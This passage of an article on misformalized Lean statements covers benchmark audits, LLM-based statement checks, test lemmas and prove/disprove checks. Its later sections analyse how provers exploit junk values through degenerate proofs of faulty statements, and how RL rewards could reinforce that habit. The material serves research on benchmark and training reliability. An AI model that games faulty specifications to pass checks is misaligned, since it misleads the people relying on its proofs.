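| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
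| miniF2F, early Lean 4 port | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F-v2c, corrected | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The 10,318 entries contain many duplicates, since the five benchmarks have only 6,844 problems in total. Division by zero accounts for 1,518 of the findings, natural-number subtraction for 796, functions such as roots and logarithms applied outside their domains for 540, and integer division for 538. The rest include axioms, counterexamples and minor matters such as unused variables.

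One statement can produce several findings, and many findings are harmless, so 4,833 findings in 10,318 entries do not mean that nearly half the entries are defective. The corrected benchmarks show this. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes three passes through ProofNet, which involved reading every statement, inspecting a prover's proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw, and searching for counterexamples. These passes found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, yet the corrected version, ProofNet#, still has 67 findings, against 82 for the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports more than 300 statements corrected by hand, yet its version v2c has more findings than any other version of miniF2F.

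The 398 proven findings are a better guide to real defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say each carries a machine-checkable certificate that the statement is unprovable or vacuous. But half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench and have nothing to do with junk values. Lean accepts axioms without proof, and a carelessly written one can make everything provable. In the discussion that Rute started, Alex Meiburg quoted a problem about an additive function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The benchmark states this condition as an axiom about every additive T, including the zero function, and Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from it in one line. Other axioms in the set may be harmless, since Zhu noticed that some of them state part (a) of an exercise for use in part (b).

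Another 79 findings are counterexamples, but even these need checking. Three are in miniF2F-v2c, although *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports a formal proof of every theorem in that revision. A theorem with a proof cannot have a counterexample, so the two reports cannot both be right about the same version of a statement.

The audit's counts are not always consistent. It reports 398 proven findings in the abstract and 399 in the main text. The gap is larger for ProverBench, where the main table lists 370 findings, 7 of them about natural-number subtraction. A later experiment on the same benchmark starts from 427 warnings in just three categories, 89 of them about subtraction. Different versions of the checkers may explain the discrepancies. The totals are good enough to show which hazards are common, but not to compare benchmarks precisely.

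### Filtering the warnings with a language model

The later experiment tested whether a language model can discard false alarms. The model receives the theorem, the warning and relevant facts, for instance that a prime is at least 2, and determines whether there is a guard that the tactics failed to find. The guard might be a variable's type, such as the positive reals, or a condition in a structure that one of its fields is positive.

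Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found no guard in 42 cases and a guard in the other 13. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.3% of the warnings correctly, GPT-5.2 81.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.5%. DeepSeek-V3 classified 68.5% correctly, because it kept nearly every warning.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A filter that kept all 55 warnings would classify 42 of them correctly, or 76%, and GPT-5.2 classified 45 correctly. It discarded 17 warnings, of which 10 were false alarms and 7 were real. For someone cleaning a benchmark, those 7 are the serious mistakes, since nobody will look at them again.

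On all of ProverBench, GPT-5.2 cut 427 warnings to 277. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it kept every warning known to be real, which is hard to reconcile with the 7 real warnings it discarded from a sample of the same benchmark. The labels are also uncertain, because DeepSeek-V3 reportedly kept 17 false alarms from a sample that contained only 13. The rates for GPT-5.2 fit a sample of 42 real warnings and 13 false alarms, while those for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini fit 37 and 17.

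Running the filter on the 55 warnings costs 9 to 42 cents. Using it to sort warnings, so that a person reads the likely faults first, is safer than using it to delete them. Even a warning that the filter correctly keeps may be harmless, because "real" here means only that no guard exists. Both warnings about the theorem `demo` would count as real.

### Comparing the statement with the problem

A Lean statement can pass every static checker and still not match the original problem, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also showed language models the two side by side. They asked about six types of error for each of 92 problems, for a total of 552 yes-or-no questions. Bug reports or later corrections supplied the right answers.

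With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, but only 24% of GPT-5.2's alarms and 30% of Claude's were correct. GPT-5.2 answered 55% of the questions correctly and Claude 68%. If these rates are pooled over all the questions, the right answer was "yes" to only about 80 of them, so always answering "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. A reviewer who follows up every alarm will find most of the errors, but will also have to check two or three false alarms for each one.

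Some of the false alarms may be correct about the statement and wrong only about the type of error. The instructions list truncating division under "domain mismatch", yet they classify the fault in 1/2 < n/9, where division on ℕ rounds down, as a "definition mismatch". A model that followed the written definition would diagnose this fault correctly but be scored as making a false alarm and a miss. Junk-value faults are spread over several of the six types, so the results don't include a separate detection rate for them. *FormalRx* (2026) uses a finer scheme with a separate type for truncation. Its prompt also requires the model to point to the faulty code and write a corrected statement, both of which a reviewer can check.

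*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked the model Qwen3.5-122B a simpler question, whether a Lean statement is faithful to the original. The test used 1,527 labelled statements, mostly from textbook exercises. The model's readable verdicts were correct 84.5% of the time, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful statements. About 90% of its alarms on the textbook exercises were correct, a far higher share than in the audit. This is partly because roughly 60% of the statements in the sample were unfaithful, so even random alarms would often have been correct. On graduate-level statements, only 40 of its 78 alarms were correct.

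Che and colleagues compared the model with evidence from Lean, counting only counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. This evidence exposed 47 statements, about 5% of the unfaithful ones. The human annotator had labeled two of the 47 as faithful. Both were versions of an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook, stated for natural numbers, and the annotator had missed that they are false in the degenerate case n = 0. Most of the other unfaithful statements were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original, which no test of the formal statement alone can detect.

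Adding Lean's evidence to the model's prompt did not help, because the model had already flagged most of the same statements. Using the evidence as a veto worked slightly better, changing seven verdicts and improving five of them.

The way a model reviews a statement also matters. One common method, back-translation, has a language model turn the Lean statement into English and another compare the result with the original. The method is poorly suited to junk values, because a − b becomes "a minus b" whether or not the subtraction truncates. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* compares such a judge with human Lean experts on translations of miniF2F problems by the Kimina autoformalizer:

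| Attempts per problem | Correct according to the automated judge | Correct according to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt the judge was too strict, and with 128 it was too lenient, probably because it had many more chances to accept a bad translation. The humans looked only at the first translation that compiled, so the two columns do not always cover the same statements. For another translator, Herald, the judge's figure at 128 attempts was 97.5% and the humans' was 62.7%.

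A language model's estimate of the share of correct statements can be close to a manual count for one benchmark and far from it for another. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged about 65% of the ProofNet statements it examined to be correct. That is near the 68% implied by the 118 errors found during the making of ProofNet#, although the two may not agree on which statements are wrong. For miniF2F, GPT-4.1's estimate was 83%, whereas the manual revision found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. The revision also counted simplifications, which a more lenient judge might accept.

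A more exact check is possible when a trusted formal statement already exists. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes BEq, which tries to prove in Lean that a new statement is equivalent to the trusted one. The comparison therefore uses the values Lean actually assigns to expressions such as division by zero. But the proof search is limited, so failing to find a proof does not show that the statements differ. BEq also cannot detect an error that appears in both statements.

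### Inflated and deflated scores

When Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements, their two small provers went from 0 successes to 3 and 2. No prover could have succeeded on the original statements, so the test shows that some of the repaired problems were within the provers' reach. It gives only a rough estimate of how many, because the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 20 runs from about 3% to 38%.

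The same audit reports the opposite effect for ProofNet. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried had lower pass rates on the statements that ProofNet# had strengthened than on the weaker originals. The audit gives no figures for this comparison.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* supplies figures for both effects. The test half of miniF2F had 13 unprovable statements and 45 that the revisers call excessively simplified, meaning that the formal goal was much easier than the original problem. Five provers had 32 attempts at each problem:

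| Prover | Unprovable statements solved after repair, of 13 | Simplified statements solved before and after repair, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 4 | 21, then 10 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4 | 33, then 13 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 5 | 33, then 24 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5 | 37, then 27 |
| Goedel-V2 | 8 | 42, then 36 |

On a test set of 244 problems, repairing the unprovable statements raised the five provers' scores by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, while repairing the simplified ones lowered them by 2.5 to 8.2 points. For Goedel-V2, the strongest prover, the gain from these two repairs slightly exceeded the loss, but its score on the whole test set fell from 82.0% to 74.2% because the revision also made many other statements harder.

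The ranking of the provers changed less than their scores. Goedel-V2 came first and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B second on both versions, and the gap between the weakest and strongest of the five grew slightly, from 32 to 33 points. The effect of junk values alone remains unmeasured. The revisers traced the unprovable statements to errors such as missing brackets and wrong Mathlib functions, and the simplified ones to omitted parts, added assumptions and wrong types. Only some of these errors involve an undefined operation.

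## Testing definitions and trying to prove and disprove each statement

Two further checks use proofs to find faults that a scan misses. An author can prove small, known facts about each new definition, and can run a prover on the statement and its negation to see whether either is suspiciously easy to prove. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relies on both checks, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes how they work.

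### Test lemmas

A test lemma is a small fact proved about a definition to show that it behaves as intended. One definition in the collection was for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)               -- before
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)     -- after
```

A polynomial in Lean has a coefficient for every i, and those above the degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial therefore satisfies the first version, which requires every coefficient to be odd, and any theorem with that hypothesis is vacuous. Trying to prove that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the fault. Proving that 1 + 2x does not have odd coefficients would have worked with both versions, because if nothing satisfies a definition, you can prove that any given example fails it. Testing a definition therefore requires at least one example that should satisfy it and one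 that should not.

The collection's definition of polynomial growth had a subtler fault that wrongly excluded the integers under addition, a standard example of a group with polynomial growth. The growth function of a group counts the elements that are products of at most n generators. The group has polynomial growth if this count is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The formal definition required this bound for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, for the identity element, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. With d = 0 the bound is constant, so only finite groups satisfy the definition.

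Unlike the definition for odd coefficients, this one has many examples, so a test on a finite group would have passed. Gromov proved that every finitely generated group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. This definition would have made that famous theorem easy to prove, because in a finite group the subgroup containing only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index. The corrected definition requires the bound only for n > 0.

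The current version of the collection has 7,559 statements. Of these, 2,144 are test lemmas and 608 are API statements, which develop the basic theory of a new definition. The repository contains complete proofs of about 98% of each of these two kinds. The proofs are needed because a test lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof does not check the definition.

The tests are unevenly spread. The collection has 1,455 supporting statements for 345 research statements from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences, but only 654 for 2,770 research statements on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Part of the difference is reasonable, since each OEIS sequence needs its own definition, while many Erdős problems can use Mathlib's definitions.

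### A definition that passes its tests

A definition can pass many tests before its junk value appears. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below, `primes r x` counts the primes up to x that leave remainder r, and `lead x` is how far the remainder-3 primes are ahead:

```lean
def primes (r x : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  Nat.count (fun p => Nat.Prime p ∧ p % 4 = r) (x + 1)
def lead (x : ℕ) : ℕ := primes 3 x - primes 1 x

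example : lead 3 = 1 := by decide +kernel
example : lead 11 = 2 := by decide +kernel
example : lead 17 = 0 := by decide +kernel

theorem never_behind (x : ℕ) : 0 ≤ lead x := Nat.zero_le _
```

All three tests pass, and so would a test at any x up to 26,860. At x = 26,861 the remainder-1 primes go ahead for the first time, so the true lead is −1, but Lean returns 0.

The theorem `never_behind` looks like the claim that the remainder-3 primes never fall behind. That claim is false, but the formal theorem has a one-line proof because every natural number is at least 0. Trying to prove the theorem quickly exposes this mismatch, which thousands of tests would miss. A static checker that reads only the theorem would also miss it, because the subtraction is inside the definition.

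Another statement about the same definition is much harder to catch:

```lean
∀ x, lead x = 0 → primes 3 x = primes 1 x
```

Truncation makes this false, but the smallest counterexample is 26,861, so a search through the first 20,000 values would not find one. Converting the counts to integers before subtracting fixes both statements. The first becomes false, as it should be, and the second becomes true.

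Real libraries run the same risk. Sequencelib is a Lean library with more than 25,000 OEIS sequences and more than 1.6 million proved facts about their values. When Moreira announced the library on a mailing list for OEIS contributors (*Sequencelib*, 2026), Andrei Zabolotskii objected that it accepted machine-generated formulas whenever it found no counterexample. He thought the formula for one sequence, A105062, was almost surely wrong. Another, A003860, is a finite sequence and should be undefined after its last listed term, but a total function in Lean keeps returning numbers. The developers responded by adding a "low confidence" label to some sequences with few known values.

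### Running a prover in both directions

A prover can audit a statement by trying three related goals. Write H for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion:

```lean
theorem target : ∀ n : ℕ, H n → C n := by sorry
theorem target_false : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, H n → C n := by sorry
theorem target_vacuous : ∀ n : ℕ, H n → False := by sorry
```

The second goal negates the whole statement, so a single counterexample proves it. If it negated only the conclusion, the prover would have to show that C fails for every n that satisfies H, which is usually far more than a disproof requires. The third goal directly tests whether the statement is vacuous.

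Firsching and Lezeau, two of the collection's developers, said in a talk that a statement is probably misformalized if it or its negation is trivially provable. The next step is to look at how the proof works, starting with any counterexample. For instance, the ProverBench problem with an unrelated z in its conclusion asks for a proof that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. Voss and Zhu (2025) include a one-line refutation that sets z to 3 and the other variables to 1. The claim then becomes that 3 does not divide 3. Since xᵐ + yⁿ is 2 for these values, the counterexample shows that the error is the stray z.

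A disproof can also reveal an error in the original mathematical statement. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, disproved a remark about Erdős problem 730 with the counterexample n = 10,003 and m = 10,005. Neither number is a degenerate case, and the mistake was in the remark itself, not in its Lean formalization.

These tests help only if someone reads the results. In the prime number theorem project, AlphaProof proved the faulty inequality very quickly, which should have been a warning. Tao observed that a person writing the proof might have noticed how easy it was, but an automated tool may not. He also expected the project to catch the error eventually, when someone tried to use the inequality in a later proof.

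Formalizing a known solution is a more demanding check of a statement, though it isn't possible for open conjectures. Myers encourages people to do this for olympiad problems. If the intended argument works in Lean from start to finish, that is much better evidence that the statement is correct than a short proof found by a machine.

### Corrections in Formal Conjectures

Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection. AlphaProof also runs on new submissions before they are merged, and it regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the whole repository. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the results of those regular runs mainly reveals misformalizations.

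Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far:

| Class | Typical cause | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | wrong quantifier or missing hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Semantic | misunderstanding of Lean's types or operations | 103 (35%) |
| Implicit convention | condition that the source leaves unsaid | 23 (8%) |
| Reporting | error introduced as the literature repeats a problem | 15 (5%) |
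| Syntactic | misplaced brackets | 9 (3%) |
| Mathematical | error in the original problem | 1 (0.3%) |

The classification does not count junk values separately. Its semantic class includes truncated subtraction, but also errors that involve no undefined operation. For example, a formal version of Erdős problem 274, which is about dividing a group into cosets, used a Mathlib notion of partition that combines subgroups by generating a larger subgroup instead of taking their union. That version also required more than one part by writing `1 < P.parts.ncard`. Since `ncard` is 0 for an infinite set, the condition also excluded infinite partitions. The junk value was useful here because the problem concerns finite partitions. The repaired version states the finiteness requirement explicitly.

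The corrections that turn on a degenerate case fall into four of the six classes:

| Statement | Degenerate case | Effect | Repair | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd coefficients | coefficients above the degree | no polynomial qualifies | stop at the degree | Semantic |
| Polynomial growth | n = 0 | only finite groups qualify | require n > 0 | Semantic |
| Problem 58 on Ben Green's list | small N | refutable | require N to be sufficiently large | Implicit convention |
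| Erdős 128 | subgraphs with edges removed | trivial | use induced subgraphs, which keep all their edges | Implicit convention |
| Erdős 918 | subgraphs with no edges | no graph qualifies | change "= ℵ₀" to "≤ ℵ₀" | Reporting |
| Erdős 728 | n = 1 | easy to prove | add an upper bound and make ε small | Mathematical |

Green's problem asks whether the sum of two fairly large subsets of {1, …, N} must contain a composite number. The first formal version allowed N = 1. In that case both sets are {1} and their sum is {2}, which contains no composite number because 2 is prime.

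Erdős 728 shows how an easy case can hide behind reasonable-looking conditions. The original formal statement asked, for all positive ε and C, for natural numbers a, b and n with n > 0 such that

- a and b are both greater than εn,
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
- a + b > n + C·log n.

The natural-number subtraction never truncates, because the last condition makes a + b greater than n. But the statement has an easy solution at n = 1, where log n is 0 and C has no effect. One solution is a = k and b = k + 1 for any k greater than ε. The second condition then requires k!·(k + 1)! to divide (2k)!, which it always does, since the quotient is a Catalan number. The repaired statement adds the condition a + b < n + C′·log n for a constant C′ larger than C. This rules out the easy solution, because at n = 1 it requires a + b to be less than 1.

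When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, its statement can leave the answer's type unspecified. In `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, the solver can replace `sorry` with either the natural number 0 or the rational number 1, because Lean infers the type from the answer. The collection now declares the type of each answer in advance.

An audit of 100 of the collection's statements, none of them open conjectures, found 14 that did not match their sources despite these precautions, and the true number may be higher. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. AlphaProof had attempted each of the 100 statements ten times with a small search budget and ten times with a budget 16 times as large. It disproved none of them, including the four unprovable ones.

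### Conjectures about integer sequences

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, required an AI agent to prove test lemmas. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, combines a language model with Lean and AlphaProof. They had Google's Gemini select 500 open conjectures from the OEIS and translate them into Lean, and 492 remained after a Lean upgrade. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. The agent proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers then judged to be correctly formalized and previously unproven. The other 448 had no proof to prompt such a review.

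The agent also tried 353 Erdős problems from DeepMind's collection and solved nine. Two of the nine, problems 125 and 741(i), originally referred only to the "density" of a set. Tsoukalas and colleagues read this as natural density, the limit of the proportion of numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit does not exist for every set. The agent's proofs under that reading exposed the ambiguity. The problems now specify lower and upper density, which always exist, and the agent solved them again in that form.

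For *OEIS OPEN*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models, which could settle each conjecture by proving either it or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski used the statements as they were and expected some to be misformalized, but argued that the risk is low because conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve integers and elementary operations, rather than objects that depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions.

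That removes one source of error, but natural-number subtraction is an elementary operation too. One conjecture the models disproved is about A046969, a sequence of denominators from Stirling's series. It claims that, under certain conditions, a(n)/12 − n is divisible by 6. At n = 236,791 the difference is 1,181 − 236,791 = −235,610, which is not a multiple of 6. Natural-number subtraction would give 0, which is a multiple of 6, so this case would no longer refute the conjecture.

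Another disproof had to rule out a junk value explicitly. In A232616, a(n) is the least m such that the numbers 2ᵏ − k, for k from 1 to m, leave every remainder on division by n. The conjecture gives an upper bound for a(n), and it fails at n = 550,172. The disproof shows that any m that works must be at least 17,135,927, which exceeds the bound. But if no m worked, the minimum of the empty set would be 0 and the bound would hold. The proof therefore also shows by computation that some m works.

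Readers soon found faulty statements in the benchmark. After Adamczewski shared the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) on the OEIS contributors' mailing list, D. S. McNeil pointed to a conjecture that a(n) is defined for every positive n, which a model had "disproved" by taking n = 0. Checking the first terms tests only the definition of the sequence, so it could not have caught this error in the conjecture's range of n. Another language model, which had access to the OEIS entry when rewriting the proof in English, flagged that 0 is not positive. Antti Karttunen found a second faulty disproof, which depended on confusing two sequences.

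The first of these cost about $1 to settle and the second less than $1. Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture settled for under $5. The threshold is based on a rough impression, not a measured error rate, and it probably also flags many sound results, since the models' average cost per settled conjecture was only $6 to $10. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention, so a low cost may only mean that nobody had tried to settle them before.

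A cheap proof is more suspicious when experts already know that the problem is hard. Thomas Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) based on their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. If a model solved one of them for a dollar, the formal statement would be the first thing to check.

An expensive failed attempt is harder to interpret. In the OEIS benchmark, the share of settled conjectures rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, and had not clearly levelled off at $200 per conjecture. A statement that a $50 attempt fails to settle may still have a short proof that depends on a junk value.

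## Training a prover on statements that may have degenerate proofs

A benchmark problem with a short proof that relies on a junk value distorts a prover's score. In a training set, the same problem could also change how the prover approaches other problems, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens.

### How a prover could learn the habit

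Suppose a prover makes 16 attempts at one statement. Each proof that Lean accepts gets a reward of +1, and each failure gets −1. Two attempts succeed, both through a junk value. The mean reward is

(2 · 1 + 14 · (−1)) / 16 = −0.75.

A common training method subtracts this mean from each reward as a baseline. The two accepted proofs get 1 + 0.75 = +1.75, and the 14 failures get −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts with positive numbers and less likely to repeat the others.

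This calculation doesn't depend on how the two proofs work. If one of them had been the intended proof, both would still get +1.75. A failed attempt that followed the intended argument but got stuck on the last step would get −0.25, the same as an attempt that made no sense, so training would make the intended argument slightly less likely.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes provers trained with GRPO, a method of this kind that usually also divides the results by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here that would give about +2.65 and −0.38. The developers also tried three extra rewards for features of the proof, such as the number of tactics and how much work each tactic automates. With the plain success-or-failure reward, one model's pass rate rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. One extra reward did slightly better than this, and the other two did slightly worse. None of the three extra rewards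 compares the proof with the original problem, so they would not separate a degenerate proof from the intended one either.

The size of the adjustment depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Accepted proofs out of 16 | Mean reward | Each accepted proof gets | Each failure gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 16 | +1 | 0 | – |

If only proofs earn a reward, a refutable statement stays in the first row of the table because no attempt to prove it can succeed. It wastes computing time, but the prover learns nothing from it. A statement with a degenerate proof can move down the table until every attempt succeeds. After that it has no further effect on training, so one such statement does limited damage. A prover would need many statements that can be proved with the same few steps before it learned to rely on those steps in general.

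Such moves exist, and they also have sound uses:

| Move | Faulty statement that it proves | Sound use |
|---|---|---|
| Split off the case where a denominator is 0 | Some rational x has 1/x = 0 | Proving (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c for every c |
| Show that a series or integral diverges, then replace it with 0 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … ≤ 1 | Proving the change-of-variables formula for every function g |
| Derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | The FormalMATH problem in which a sum over the divisors of 0 has to equal 1 | Ruling out an impossible case |

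A prover without these moves would be worse at Lean. However, a prover might wrongly learn to try them before looking for the mathematical idea. If the statement is sound, this only wastes time, because consistent hypotheses yield no contradiction. If the statement is faulty, the user gets a finished proof, whereas a failed attempt might have prompted them to recheck the statement. The same habit would be useful in a prover meant to audit statements.

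### What the evidence shows

The clearest published example is a model's proof of a CombiBench problem, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues print in their audit. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is called ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in the infinite word, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. The early formal version did not exclude 0 as a period smaller than N, so its hypotheses contradict each other. The model's proof derives the theorem from that contradiction and never uses the definition of a ubiquitous word. Lean would reject the printed code because one line states 2ⁿ ≥ 2 but cites a lemma that gives only 2ⁿ ≥ 1. The repair is small, since the argument needs only N > 0.

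This is weak evidence about training, because the audit does not name the model or describe its training, and a single proof cannot show that the model does this regularly. The fault is also not strictly a junk value.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof of the miniF2F problem about the fourth root of 11 comes closer. That prover did train by reinforcement learning, and the contradiction in the hypotheses came from rounding 1/4 down to 0. But a single simplifying tactic exposed the contradiction, and almost any prover would try it early, whatever it had learned from faulty statements.

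ByteDance's own account of *Seed-Prover 1.5*, from December 2025, lists 15 Erdős problems that the system solved. ByteDance says that the problems it solved were either mathematically fairly simple or misformalized, so that the system proved a trivial or simplified version. The list leaves out the misformalized problems, and ByteDance doesn't say how many there were or what was wrong with them, so junk values may have caused many of these misformalizations or none.

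Seed-Prover may have found degenerate proofs for some of the Erdős problems on ByteDance's published list. The list includes problem 728, whose original formal version had an easy solution at n = 1, and problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of 124 than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the misformalization until the trivial proof appeared. ByteDance does not specify which versions of these two problems Seed-Prover proved.

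Seed-Prover's training curves, by contrast, suggest that the prover was not just getting better at exploiting faulty statements. The share of training attempts that succeeded rose from about 50% to nearly 90% over more than 1,000 steps. Tricks that work only on faulty training statements could produce that rise, but they cannot explain why the prover's score on 200 test problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, rose at the same time. The prover could still have learned to exploit faulty statements alongside the real improvement, and a test on mostly sound problems would not reveal this.

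Nobody appears to have measured how many training proofs depend on junk values. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives the nearest figure. For problems with exactly one correct answer, its test flags a formal statement as faulty if Lean accepts proofs for two different answers. In one screen of 626 problems, it flagged 1.8%, or about 11.

That figure describes statements written for evaluation, and it includes faults of every kind. It also leaves out any junk-value fault that changes the answer without making a second answer provable. In the problem about the least n with 1/2 < n/9, for example, Lean accepts only 9. Developers who have the training proofs could get a direct estimate by having experts read a random sample.

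### Filtering the training statements

Developers have filtered out statements with contradictory hypotheses since at least 2024. For *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) had a model translate 869,659 competition problems and exercises from ordinary language into Lean. One translation assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and concluded that an angle θ equals 5π/3. The researchers had the prover try to derive `False` from each statement's hypotheses, and discarded the statement if it succeeded. For the statement about θ, the proof of `False` took one line, which applied the hypothesis to z = 1.

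A language model also graded the statements, and the researchers dropped those it rated "fair" or "poor". After both filters, 712,073 statements remained. At least 20% of the model's translations were still incorrect after the quality filtering. To avoid wasting time on false statements, the system searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped when it found either.

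This early system used no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on every proof and disproof that Lean accepted, then repeated the process with the improved model. Fine-tuning on accepted proofs carries the same risk as rewarding them, because a proof that relies on a junk value becomes a training example. Repeating the process does help the filter, which can find only the contradictions that the current prover can derive. A developer who filters the statements once, with a weak prover, may leave contradictions that the prover learns to find during training.

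*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a newer check on the finished proof, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The motivating case was a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The statement seemed faithful when back-translated, but two of its hypotheses could not both hold.

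Running this check on every accepted training proof should catch the CombiBench argument. It would not catch the proof that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is at most 1, because that proof has no contradictory hypotheses and does use the conclusion, where it replaces the sum with 0.

AlphaProof's training also included disproofs. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of Gemini translated about a million informal problems into Lean. AlphaProof then trained by proving or disproving millions of formal problems, and each verified result reinforced its language model. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2025.

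Rewarding disproofs makes refutable statements useful for training. A prover limited to proofs would always fail on FormalMATH 5164, the problem about the sets M and N, but one that may also disprove statements can earn a reward by showing that 2 belongs to M and not to N. It also practises using Lean's actual subtraction. Rewarding disproofs doesn't help with vacuous statements or statements that a junk value makes easy. These are true in Lean, so no disproof exists, and the degenerate proof still earns the reward.

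Automatic tests of the statement alone would leave most translation errors in a training set. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, evidence from Lean exposed 47 statements, of which 41 had counterexamples and only six had contradictory hypotheses. When the researchers also counted statements with a hypothesis the proof did not need, the tests flagged 85 statements, ten of them wrongly, and still caught only about 8% of the unfaithful statements.

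For training, though, a filter does not have to remove every unfaithful statement. If a translator changes a constant and the result is true and just as hard, the prover can learn as much from it as from the original. The harmful statements are those with a degenerate proof much easier than the intended one, and nobody has measured how well any filter removes them.

### What Seed-Prover's difficulty filter leaves in

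ByteDance selected Seed-Prover 1.5's training statements by difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the developers ran the starting model on each statement several times, letting it summarize a failed attempt and start again. They dropped the statements that the model proved more than three times, because it had little left to learn from them. They also dropped those it never proved.

The first rule removes statements with an obvious degenerate proof, and the second removes refutable statements. Neither removes a statement whose degenerate proof the model finds only occasionally. The example with two successes in 16 attempts would therefore stay in the training set, and each of the two proofs would get +1.75.

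For hard problems, such a filter could even raise the share of faulty statements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 difficult statements are sound and the other 50 are faulty, with degenerate proofs. If the starting model proves 10% of the sound statements and 60% of the faulty ones, each between one and three times, the filter keeps 95 sound statements and 30 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to 24%. The true figures could be much better or worse, but the possibility of such a rise is a reason to check the statements again after filtering.

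### How ByteDance's judge treats junk values

Seed-Prover 1.5 has a second trained component, the sketch model. It takes a formal theorem and a proof in ordinary language, and writes a Lean outline consisting of several lemmas without proofs and a main argument that combines them. The prover then works on the lemmas separately. Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem, but not that they are true, so ByteDance added language-model judges to the reward:

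R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7

R = −1 otherwise

N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the score from Lean's check of the outline, and S_NL is a quality score from the language models. If the models find any lemma invalid, S_NL is −1 and the outline gets −1.

Under one prompt, which includes the list of junk values, the grader judges each lemma separately. Under another, it assesses the whole outline and can either veto it or grade its structure and the usefulness of its lemmas from 0 to 10. The final score is a weighted average of the two grades (0.4 for structure and 0.6 for usefulness), multiplied by the share of the lemmas that the main argument uses. With grades of 8 for structure and 7 for usefulness, the score is 7.4 if the main argument uses every lemma and 5.9 if it uses only four of five. The threshold of 0.7 presumably corresponds to 7 on this scale, so the first outline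 would earn +1 and the second −1.

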